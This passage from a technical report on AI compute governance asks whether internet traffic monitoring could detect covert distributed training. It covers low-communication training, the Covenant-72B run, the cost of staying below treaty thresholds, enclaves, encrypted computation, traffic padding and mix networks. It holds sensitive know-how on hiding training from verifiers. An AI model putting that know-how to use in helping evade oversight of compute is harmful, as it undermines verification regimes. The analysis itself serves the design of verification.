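A verifier could use such output to roughly estimate a job's total FLOP from its number of chips and duration. For example, 1,024 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. The volume of gradients also gives some indication of the number of parameters. Jiang and colleagues did not try to infer total FLOP or the number of parameters.

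However, Huawei, the observer in these tests, had advantages that a foreign government would lack. It owned the switches, knew which chip was in which machine, and knew that the cluster was for training. LLMPrism treats any group of communicating chips as a training job and sorts every pair of chips into one of two categories, with no category for other work such as inference or weather simulation. The tests show that it can tell training jobs apart and describe them, but they provide no false-alarm rate for identifying whether a job is training at all, which matters most to a verifier.

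The customers in the tests also had no reason to disguise their traffic, though they withheld their settings for privacy. The merging step treats a single flow between two chips as proof that they share a job, which is safe only when nobody is trying to confuse the observer. The 100% accuracy covers a great many pairs of chips, but those pairs came from only five jobs, all from the company's internal customers.

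### Working from coarser measurements

Liu and colleagues, of Alibaba and Tsinghua University, independently developed a similar method that uses less detailed data, the total throughput of each network card averaged over one second. Their software breaks each card's record into its component frequencies and groups the cards whose frequencies match. It assumes that all groups are the same size and uses small delays between the bursts of traffic to work out the order of the pipeline. Alibaba knew which cards belonged to each customer's job, but not how the customer had divided the work.

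The system ran on a cloud of more than 40,000 chips with about 2,000 jobs at a time. Its purpose was to find network faults. Over six months, 98.2% of the faults it reported were real, and it missed fewer than 1% of real faults. This indirectly supports the inferred groups, since the system used them to decide which connections to test.

One-second averages can reveal a cycle of several seconds. An observer needs at least two measurements per cycle, so 60-second averages would miss even the 30-second steps that Liu and colleagues describe. *SAKURAONE* (2026) studied a working AI cluster whose switches reported traffic once a minute, which smoothed away the bursts. The switches also counted all traffic in a section of the cluster together, so the study could not attribute it to individual jobs, and a smaller job running at the same time inflated the readings for one of the jobs under study.

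### Federated learning over Wi-Fi

Researchers have also tried to recognise training that runs over ordinary connections. In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to phones or other small devices, which train it on their own data and return their updates for the server to combine. These exchanges are small by data-centre standards, but they cross a network that an outsider might be monitoring.

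In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) placed an observer at the Wi-Fi access point that connected three devices to a server. Their classifier used encrypted traffic to try to distinguish convolutional networks, common in image recognition, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. It scored at least 0.98 out of 1 when all the model types had appeared in its training data. When unfamiliar types were added, it scored about 0.91 for convolutional networks and 0.88 for recurrent ones. It still identified every convolutional network, but about 15% of the models it labelled convolutional were not, because some unfamiliar models produced similar traffic. Four to seven minutes of traffic worked best. Longer recordings blurred bursts of traffic together with idle periods.

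In *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues describe a test that comes closer to what a verifier needs. They report 100% accuracy in separating training from inference, and 95.9% in identifying four phases of training: downloading the model, training it, uploading the update and evaluating the result. Most errors confused downloading with evaluation.

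The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The testbed had one server and two small client devices. The training traffic came from an image classifier and a model that recognises human activity, while all the inference traffic came from a third model that detects objects in pictures. The traffic classifier may therefore have learned to tell the applications apart rather than to distinguish training from inference. Running the same model in both modes would have shown which it had learned.

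The result for the phases is more convincing because it compares different moments of the same training process, and a large upload after a period of local work is an obvious clue. Neither team tested large language models. Both placed their observer on the local network, where it could follow each device separately, so the experiments don't show whether the pattern would stand out among the mixed traffic on a long-distance cable.

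## Spreading a training run over many sites

Gradients that cross a data centre in under half a second would take days to cross an ordinary internet connection. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 weight updates to train. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, sending and receiving the gradients for one update would take eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Developers who want to train across several sites therefore need either much faster connections or training methods that send much less data.

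### One owner or many contributors

Distributed training, broadly defined, is any training run spread over several sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use the term only for runs in which one organisation coordinates all the sites, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. They call a run decentralised when a community contributes the computers and no central body is in charge. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on contributors' machines on different continents. They concede that every project so far has relied on some central coordination.

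A decentralised project has to recruit volunteers or paid strangers, so it advertises. A covert project would have a single owner and no need for recruits, though it might rely on the same slow connections. Public decentralised runs are therefore good evidence of what is technically possible, but they help little in judging how easily anyone would notice a hidden run.

### Giant data centres joined by fibre

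Large companies may split a run simply because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Shilov (2026) reported in November, in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, that power and cooling limits were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to link regions. Google had already divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia had tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

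Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a power plant with spare capacity. The sites are connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre and draw 10 gigawatts in total. They train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion tokens. This takes about 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days allows 4.8 seconds per step.

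Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second per step for the exchange between sites, so that communication lengthens the run by no more than 5%. A signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre, so the difficulty is the volume of data rather than the distance. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

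Internet traffic analysis would reveal almost nothing about a training run spread over sites that draw hundreds of megawatts. The gradients would travel on private cables, and such sites are visible to satellites and grid operators anyway. Developers who want to hide a run have to use small sites, which usually have ordinary internet connections.

### Training with little communication

In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Arthur Douillard published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own complete copy of the model for many steps before the sites compare results.

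Suppose that there are M sites, all starting from the same weights, θ. Each trains its copy on different text for H steps and ends with slightly different weights, from θ_1 at the first site to θ_M at the last. Each site then subtracts its new weights from the old ones, and the sites average the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

They use this average to update θ, and every site starts the next round from the updated θ. The update has momentum, which means it partly continues in the direction of earlier rounds. Douillard's team found that this works much better than simply averaging the sites' weights.

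Communicating once every H steps instead of at every step cuts the total traffic by a factor of H. The team went up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. Adding sites reduces quality more, because the copies drift apart while they train alone, and the average of several good updates can be worse than any one of them. Epoch AI interprets later experiments as showing that going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5.

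Compression reduces the traffic further. Sites can send each number with fewer bits (quantisation) or send only the largest numbers (sparsification). Both make the update less accurate, so sites usually record what they left out and add it to the next update, a technique called error feedback. The reduction from compression multiplies the reduction from exchanging updates less often. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates every 100 steps and sent 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which together cut traffic about 400-fold.

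The original DiLoCo reduced total traffic but not the peak, because every site still sent its whole update at once and waited for the others. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. An observer would see a smaller, steadier flow instead of a large burst at the end of each round.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which sites no longer have to keep pace with one another. Each site trains at its own speed and exchanges fragments with a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits for a minimum number of sites (one in most of the tests), allows a short grace period for others, and merges whatever has arrived. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down misses some rounds.

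The team was mainly interested in chip failures. They simulated the failures expected among 1.2 million chips if each failed once a year on average. Conventional training that drops failed machines and carries on would spend 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for the new system with eight groups of chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with the new system under these conditions scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, against 69.7 for the conventional method, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The system also coped with a mix of faster and slower chips.

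These tests were small by current standards. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, the 5-billion-parameter runs used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP each, and no more than 16 groups ever trained at once. Sites that work at their own speed are harder to detect by traffic analysis because they no longer produce the shared rhythm that makes training easy to recognise inside a data centre. However, they all have to keep contacting the same synchroniser, and an observer could look for that pattern.

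Reinforcement learning is easier to spread, because a machine can generate attempts at a task with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that started from an existing one. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the decentralised training may not be the cause.

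### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run that is the best evidence that large models can be trained over the internet. Covenant AI, a start-up, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 per round.

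Strangers might submit useless or copied work, so a validator tested their updates on small samples of text and chose which to include. A blockchain recorded the participants and handled their rewards. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company, rather than connecting to one another directly. An observer watching one participant's connection would therefore see traffic to and from a common cloud service.

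In each round, participants trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds. Computing therefore took up 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, which used a model one-seventh the size.

The size of an exchange follows from the compression method. The software divided each update into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each. Every number sent took up 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position in the chunk. Compared with sending everything at 32 bits, the saving is

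(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

A full update for 72.7 billion parameters fills 291 GB at 32 bits, so a compressed one comes to about 2 GB. Averaged over the whole round of 1,270 seconds, each participant uploaded

2 × 10^9 bytes × 8 / 1,270 seconds ≈ 12.5 million bits per second

which is well within the capacity of many home connections. Downloads were heavier, because each participant needed everyone else's update. With 20 participants that makes 38 GB per round, or about 240 megabits per second.

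These volumes are too large for the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues assume, 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, the downloads alone would take ten minutes. Participants probably had faster connections, and on slower ones the share of time spent computing would have been well below 94.5%.

Combining 30 local steps with 146-fold compression reduced each participant's uploads by a factor of about 4,400. That removes most of the 190,000-fold gap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated between training and text inference. At the rate they assume, eight chips serving customers would send about 1.3 megabits of text per second. A Covenant participant with eight chips uploaded only about ten times as much, though it downloaded nearly 200 times as much.

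The finished model, Covenant-72B, is roughly as good as conventionally trained models of its size from a few years earlier. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fully controlled, and the data may explain much of the result. Before a final phase of training on higher-quality text, the model scored only 62.5% on MMLU. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training text. The results rule out a disastrous loss of quality from distributing the training, but better data could have offset a moderate one.

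Each participant in the run needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 16 that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. At 1,270 seconds a round, the 6,190 rounds would have taken about three months. In that time, about 17 sites of roughly the permitted size got halfway to the treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, and at the same pace they would have passed it in another three or four months.

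No larger run of this type seems to have followed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, May 2026) named Covenant-72B as the largest published run in the DiLoCo family, and newer work has been experimental. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026), for example, each participant trained only one block of a model, so nobody needed enough memory for the whole. A small text model trained this way on one machine had an error score of 1.36, close to the score of about 1.32 from conventional training. Over the public internet, the error score rose to 1.81.

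### What it would cost to stay below the reporting size

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a serious gap in the draft treaty that the institute produced. He models a developer who keeps each site to at most 16 H100-equivalents, links the sites at 100 megabits per second, and trains for up to two years. He then estimates the cheapest hardware that would pass each of three legal or proposed thresholds.

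| Threshold (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Arithmetic performed (FLOP) | Equivalent ordinary training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last two columns differ because a scattered run wastes arithmetic in two ways, the first of which is imperfect coordination. Rahman multiplies together separate penalties for training alone between exchanges, compressing updates, averaging many copies and, where necessary, splitting a copy between sites. Training alone loses 2–10% and compression about 1%. Averaging usually loses the most, and in the modelled runs it leaves between 15% and 90% of the arithmetic's value. In the $3.8 billion case, all the penalties together leave 39%, so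 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP achieve what 10^26 would without them.

Memory causes the other loss. A small site can hold only a small model, and adding more sites mostly means putting more text through models of the same size. A model learns less and less from additional text, so at some point a larger model would make better use of the computation. The $3.8 billion case trains a model of 180 billion parameters on about 50 times as much text per parameter as would be optimal, which leaves only 21% of the remaining value:

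2.5 × 10^26 × 0.39 × 0.21 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

Rahman therefore proposes limiting memory as well as speed for unregistered clusters. The penalty is somewhat too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run, but fifty times the optimum is far more than this preference would explain.

The legal thresholds are easier to pass than the cost estimates imply, because the model subtracts coordination losses before comparing a run with a threshold, while the legal thresholds apply to all the operations performed. An operator in the $3.8 billion case would have performed two and a half times the number of operations set in SB 53.

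### How far to trust the estimates

Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The three cases depend on extrapolation to very different degrees.

A training run can pass 10^24 FLOP with only two copies of a 91-billion-parameter model, which is slightly larger than Covenant-72B, and about three times as much arithmetic as Covenant-72B's training. This estimate is solid, since even one site at the treaty's hardware limit would pass 10^24 FLOP in only about two years at full capacity.

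The 10^25 case needs 34 copies, compared with 20 for Covenant-72B, and over 50 times as much arithmetic. Such a run is plausible, but nobody has shown that one stays stable for so long.

The 10^26 case needs about 2,350 copies, nearly 150 times as many as in the experiments behind the penalties. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that the arithmetic needed grows by a factor of 1.5 with every eightfold increase in copies, provides a rough check. At 34 copies, the rule implies that a scattered run needs 2.0 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary one, compared with 2.7 in Rahman's model. At 2,350 copies, the rule gives 4.5 and the model 2.5. Using 4.5 would reduce the value of the $3.8 billion run from 2.1 × 10^25 to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both calculations draw on the same published experiments, so even close agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is right.

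Covenant-72B came out after Rahman first built the model, and it made some of the model's assumptions look cautious. Rahman then raised the assumed compression from 16-fold to 150-fold. Covenant-72B supports the model's communication figures, but it doesn't test how well averaging thousands of updates works.

Some assumptions favour the developer, such as an unlimited supply of good text. Rahman mentions tens of trillions of tokens at the upper end, but the figures for the $3.8 billion case imply about 235 trillion, using the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. A developer without that much text would have to train on the same text repeatedly, with diminishing returns.

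Another is time. A long run makes sense only if progress is slow, since otherwise a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman calculates the longest sensible run by dividing one by the combined annual growth rates of hardware, software and spending. With the slow growth expected under the treaty the answer is 740 days, but at current rates it is about four and a half months. The EU AI Act and SB 53 apply now, without a treaty to slow anyone down. An operator who wanted to pass their thresholds in four and a half months would need at least five times as much hardware as the model estimates. (The time limit also explains why the first two costs are lower than the prices of chips for a 90-day run given earlier.)

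The costs cover only hardware, not electricity, staff, or the effort of keeping 4,706 sites secret for two years, which may be the hardest part. Rahman expects whistleblowers and chip tracking to be more useful against such a project than monitoring internet traffic.

### Distance from the frontier

Most companies don't publish how much computation they use, so the figures for their models below are estimates by Epoch AI. The figure for Marin, an open research project, follows from the sizes of the model and its training text. Marin's latest run began in September 2026 on donated computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

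| Training run | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (over the internet) | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8 |
| Covenant-72B (over the internet) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 44 times |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 140 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 times |

Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier training runs had recently been growing about fivefold a year. If growth continued at that rate after Grok 4, a 2025 model, the largest runs of late 2026 would use several times 10^27 FLOP.

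Training runs over the internet have grown faster than centralised ones, by about 20 times a year since 2020, though from a tiny base. Epoch AI considers much larger decentralised runs technically feasible, but doubts that they will catch up this decade because it expects projects to struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

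That obstacle applies to volunteers more than to governments, which can buy what they need. The 4,706 sites in Rahman's largest case would hold about 75,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's count at the end of 2025.

For $3.8 billion, the owner would get the equivalent of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training, the same as the estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Better algorithms would make the new model more capable than GPT-4, but it would still be far behind the models of companies that train openly. Under a treaty that limited everyone else to 10^24 FLOP, it would have had about 20 times as much training as any lawful new model.

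## What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

"Encrypted distributed computing" can mean three things, each of which defeats a different observer. Encryption in transit scrambles data while it moves between machines, so someone tapping the line can't read it. Encryption in use hides data from a machine's owner while the machine is computing on it. An anonymity system passes messages through relays so an observer can't tell who is communicating with whom.

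| Protection | Observer it defeats | What that observer still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Someone on the line who wants the content | Addresses, times and volumes |
| Encryption in use | The machine's owner, who wants the data or the model | How many machines are busy, for how long, and with how much traffic |
| Anonymity system | Someone who wants to know who communicates with whom | Who uses the system, and how much they send and receive |

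A covert project needs encryption in use if it rents its chips, because someone else controls the machines, but not if it owns them all. Encryption in transit adds so little overhead and is so common that anyone looking for such a project should assume every competent operator uses it.

Encryption does little to disguise conventional training because it hardly changes the amount of data sent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a group of 128 H100s sends 131 GB of gradients per second to other groups during training, but needs only about 85 KB of incoming text per second for inference. That gap is even wider than the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated. An observer who can measure traffic between the groups therefore doesn't need to decrypt it to tell training from inference.

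### Enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the computer's owner. The processor encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the owner's software never has. Before the customer sends anything secret, the chips produce a signed report of the software they have loaded. The customer can trace the signature back to the manufacturer to check that the hardware is genuine and is running the right program, a process called remote attestation.

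Data is unencrypted inside the chip, which computes on it at normal speed. The overhead comes from encrypting whatever leaves the chip. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI chip but not traffic on the direct links between AI chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). H100s that share a job therefore have to communicate through the main processor, which is slower. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the direct links.

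Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, on a server with eight Blackwell chips (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Well-configured inference ran 1–3% slower with it on. Training took 10–13% longer, entirely because of the encrypted exchanges between chips, and 24% longer in one test with a less precise number format.

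Poor configuration can cause much larger losses. Asad and Grunseid saw losses of 30–40% with standard inference software. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured losses of 35–63% on a single H200, an improved H100. The loss was largest when the chip handled one request at a time.

An earlier study of training gave far worse results. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that on four chips each training step took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an old language model. In a ring exchange, every chip has to encrypt what it passes on and decrypt what it receives, and it also has to compute a code each time to show that nobody has altered the data. With n chips and k separate exchanges per training step, Lee and colleagues count

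4 × k × (n − 1)

such operations. GPT-2-XL made 142 exchanges per step, which comes to 1,704 operations on four chips. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown from 41.6-fold to threefold.

Lee and colleagues had to emulate the encryption in software, because Nvidia had not released the drivers for protected training on several chips. Asad and Grunseid used the real feature on newer hardware, so their figure of 10–13% is the better estimate for a single server.

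Neither figure covers a frontier run, which needs thousands of servers. With the protection on, network cards can't read a Blackwell chip's memory directly, so data for another server has to pass through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows transfers between servers, but they found that the encrypted path to each chip carries about 10 GB per second, a fifth of the capacity of a 400-gigabit network link. At that rate, the 72 chips in the earlier example would need at least 1.9 seconds to send their 1.34 TB of gradients, instead of 0.4. That would slow a ten-second training step without making it unworkable.

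*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, concludes that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for large-scale training of the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. Hardware is becoming more suitable, though. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a system that puts 72 chips inside one protected area, and the company claims that its confidential computing reaches up to 98% of normal performance. Training frontier models in enclaves therefore looks like an engineering problem that money may solve, but nobody seems to have published a measurement at that scale.

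Low-communication training avoids most of the problem because the heavy traffic stays inside each server. Asad and Grunseid's server had eight B200s, the same number as a minimal Covenant-72B site, so a similar run could probably happen inside enclaves today with a modest loss of speed.

Customers still have to trust the chip maker, which controls the keys behind attestation. Enclaves also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. A state renting chips in a rival's territory would have reason to worry about both.

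### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The user sends encrypted numbers, and the server adds and multiplies them without learning what they are. It then returns an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. The security comes from the mathematics of the encryption, so no trusted chip is needed.

Computing on encrypted data takes far more time and memory than computing on unencrypted data. The software has to use polynomials to approximate a language model's operations other than addition and multiplication, and the encrypted numbers take up much more space than the originals. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) processed 128 tokens of encrypted text with an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. This took about six minutes, 4.5 times faster than an earlier system, which took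 1,652 seconds.

Without encryption, an H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 4 milliseconds for the same arithmetic, which makes the slowdown nearly 90,000-fold. If, optimistically, the slowdown for training is no worse, the run of 10^24 FLOP that 260 H100s could finish in 90 days would need more than 20 million of them to finish in the same time. Epoch AI's count implies that the world had the equivalent of about 15 million at the end of 2025.

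Adding chips doesn't always speed up encrypted computation. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an existing system for encrypted inference ran more slowly on eight chips than on four in every test because the links between the chips were too slow. Training frontier models under homomorphic encryption is infeasible for now, and even a thousandfold speedup would leave it about 90 times slower than ordinary training.

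### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. One common method splits every secret number into random-looking shares. To hide the number 7, for example, a user could give 52 to one server and 55 to another. Neither share reveals anything on its own, but they add up to 107, and keeping only the last two digits gives 07.

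The servers can add two secrets without communicating, since each server adds its own shares. Multiplications and comparisons generally require the servers to exchange disguised intermediate values, and a language model needs huge numbers of both. The method also fails completely if the servers pool their shares, so the user has to find server owners who won't cooperate with each other.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports some of the best recent results. Two servers processed 64 tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B in 8.9 seconds, but they first needed 134 GB of single-use random key material. PUMA, the first system tested on a model of that size, was slower, taking about five minutes per generated token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). *Federated Inference* (2026) found a slowdown of 50 to 200 times for much smaller networks, even when a single machine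 did all the work and nothing crossed a network.

Training is even harder. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) describes the overhead of directly adapting a language model in this way as prohibitive. Its method skips the backward pass, because that pass requires so much communication, and adjusts only the model's prompt. This is a much smaller task than training a frontier model.

For a covert project, the traffic may be a bigger drawback than the delay. When Ma and colleagues processed 128 tokens with GPT-Neo, a fairly small model, each server sent the other 3.9 GB in 5.1 seconds. That is about 6 gigabits per second, nearly 500 times a participant's average upload rate in the Covenant-72B run. Ordinary inference would have transferred a few hundred bytes of text.

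At the rate for GPT-Neo, the forward passes alone for Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion training tokens would require each server to send 34 exabytes (34 million TB) under multi-party computation. Each place in the actual run accounted for about 12 TB of uploads. Multi-party computation would hide the content of the work from the machines' owners but make the activity far more conspicuous to anyone watching the network.

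### Hiding the pattern

None of these techniques hides when two sites communicate or how much data they send. To hide this, an operator has to change the traffic itself by adding meaningless data (padding), delaying real data, or mixing it with other people's traffic.

Suppose a site sends 1.5 GB every 20 minutes, an average of 10 megabits per second (Mbps). An observer could easily notice the regular bursts. If the operator instead keeps the link running at a constant 40 Mbps and fills the gaps with encrypted padding, the bursts disappear. The link then carries four times as much data, 432 GB a day instead of 108 GB, and each real transfer takes five minutes. The table shows what happens at other constant rates.

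| Constant rate | Data per day | Compared with the real data | Time to deliver 1.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 108 GB | 1 times | 20 minutes |
| 40 Mbps | 432 GB | 4 times | 5 minutes |
| 240 Mbps | 2.6 TB | 24 times | 50 seconds |

A lower constant rate sends less padding but takes longer to deliver the real data. At every rate, the observer can't tell when real transfers happen and learns only an upper limit on their volume. But the observer can see that two addresses exchange encrypted data at a constant rate, day and night, for months. Most ordinary traffic rises and falls, so a level flow might attract attention.

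Hiding who is communicating with whom requires other people's traffic. In a mix network, each relay collects messages from many users, waits until it has enough, changes their encryption so that nobody can recognise them, and sends them on in a different order. An observer who sees everything entering and leaving the relay can't easily match incoming messages to outgoing ones. Tor's relays forward data with little delay so that people can browse the web, which leaves Tor open to attackers who match the timing of traffic at both ends of a connection.

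### The anonymity trilemma

Das, Meiser and colleagues (2017) proved in *Anonymity Trilemma* that a system for anonymous communication can have at most two of three properties: strong anonymity, low delay and little extra traffic. Strong anonymity, meaning that an observer's chance of success is only negligibly better than a guess, therefore requires either high delay or a lot of extra traffic.

The reason is easier to see from a rough calculation. If no message can wait longer than a fixed time, then a message that arrives now must have left its sender within that time. The observer therefore only has to consider messages sent recently:

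number of candidates ≈ messages sent per second × maximum delay in seconds

With three messages per second, real or dummy, and a maximum delay of one second, there are about three candidates. Increasing that number requires a longer delay, more dummy messages or more users. *Anonymity Trilemma*, the researchers' web page about the project, stresses the role of users. If a million messages arrive within a millisecond, even a one-millisecond delay can provide good cover.

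The theorem assumes that the observer sees all the traffic on the network but doesn't interfere with it. In a stronger version, the observer also secretly controls some of the relays. The theorem also assumes that the message has to travel from sender to recipient, though relays may delay and re-encrypt it. The original proof left out systems in which users coordinate in advance, for instance by splitting a message into shares that several of them send. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma*, extended the result to such systems and concluded that coordination isn't enough to avoid the theorem's limits, although this proof also makes technical assumptions.

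Training can tolerate much more delay than web browsing. In the Covenant-72B run, participants worked alone for 20 minutes between exchanges. If every exchange had taken ten minutes longer and everyone had waited for it, the run would have lasted 47% longer, a large but tolerable slowdown. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out strong anonymity for a training run.

Finding enough other users with similar traffic may be the harder part of hiding training in a mix network. Downloads in the Covenant-72B run averaged about 240 Mbps per participant when 20 took part. To hide 20 such sites among 1,000 users, the other 980 would have to receive data at the same rate, real or dummy. Otherwise, an observer could pick out the training sites by volume alone. If the other 980 received only dummy data, the network would carry 49 times as much dummy traffic as training traffic.

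The theorem is also of limited use for detection because it assumes an observer who sees the whole network. A government that searches the open internet but sees only part of it may miss a project with much weaker protection.

### Training inside a rented cloud

Training a model inside enclaves on rented chips is hard to check because the enclaves are designed to exclude the cloud provider, the party best placed to check. Suppose a customer rents the equivalent of 1,000 H100s for 30 days, encrypts all network traffic, and tells the provider nothing about the work.

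Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, investigated what a provider could learn from an H100 in confidential mode. They intercepted messages between the main processor and the AI chip and examined the shared memory the messages pass through. The commands were encrypted, but most of the details sent with them were not, so the provider could follow the commands' progress. Large transfers also took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal something about a transfer's size. The first rows of the table draw on these experiments, though later chips may leak less.

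| Information | Can the provider get it? |
|---|---|
| Training text, weights and gradients | No |
| Content of the commands sent to the AI chips | No |
| When commands are sent and whether they have finished | Yes, on the H100 tested |
| Size of some transfers inside the machine | Possibly, from their timing |
| Addresses, times and volumes of network traffic | Yes |
| Number of chips, length of the rental and electricity use | Yes |
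| The account that pays | Yes |

Enclaves keep the provider out only if the customer sets them up correctly. Schambach and colleagues note that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, can sometimes open a command line inside a customer's protected machine and read the data there. Their system counters this by giving the decryption keys only to a program that has itself passed an attestation check.

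Even with perfect enclaves, the provider can calculate an upper limit on the computation in a run. Hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s working at full speed for 30 days can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the provider knows that this customer could have exceeded the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP but not the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

The provider still has to find out whether the chips were training a model or serving one. If training spans many servers, the gradients cross the provider's own switches. LLMPrism, the maintenance tool tested at Huawei, needs only flow records, so it should in principle work on encrypted traffic. But nobody seems to have tested it on enclaves, where routing traffic through the main processor might change the timing. If each server trains its own copy of the model and rarely exchanges updates, the provider has much less evidence to work with.

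The customer could also divide the run among several cloud companies, each of which would see a rental below the limit. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the companies could detect this from how much data their customers exchange and with which addresses, but only if the companies share information. They also concede that the run's operators could probably mask the pattern. The number of possible suppliers is growing, since *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes using enclaves to rent chips from owners the customer has no reason to trust.

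Encryption can't stop the provider from switching the machines off. Gu and colleagues exclude such interruptions from what enclaves can prevent, as do Schambach and colleagues. A provider, or a government that regulates it, could therefore require an attestation report identifying the software for large rentals. The hardware that hides a customer's data would then also give the provider evidence about what the customer is running.

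## Searching the internet for an unknown project

Suppose a government suspects that someone is secretly training a large model but has no site to inspect. Monitoring internet traffic would find the project only if six things were true:

1. A competitive project needs more computing than one inconspicuous site can hold.
2. Its sites have to keep exchanging data.
3. Someone who can see the links between the sites is willing to report them.
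4. The exchange looks different from ordinary traffic.
5. False alarms are few enough to investigate.
6. A flagged address leads to machines and people.

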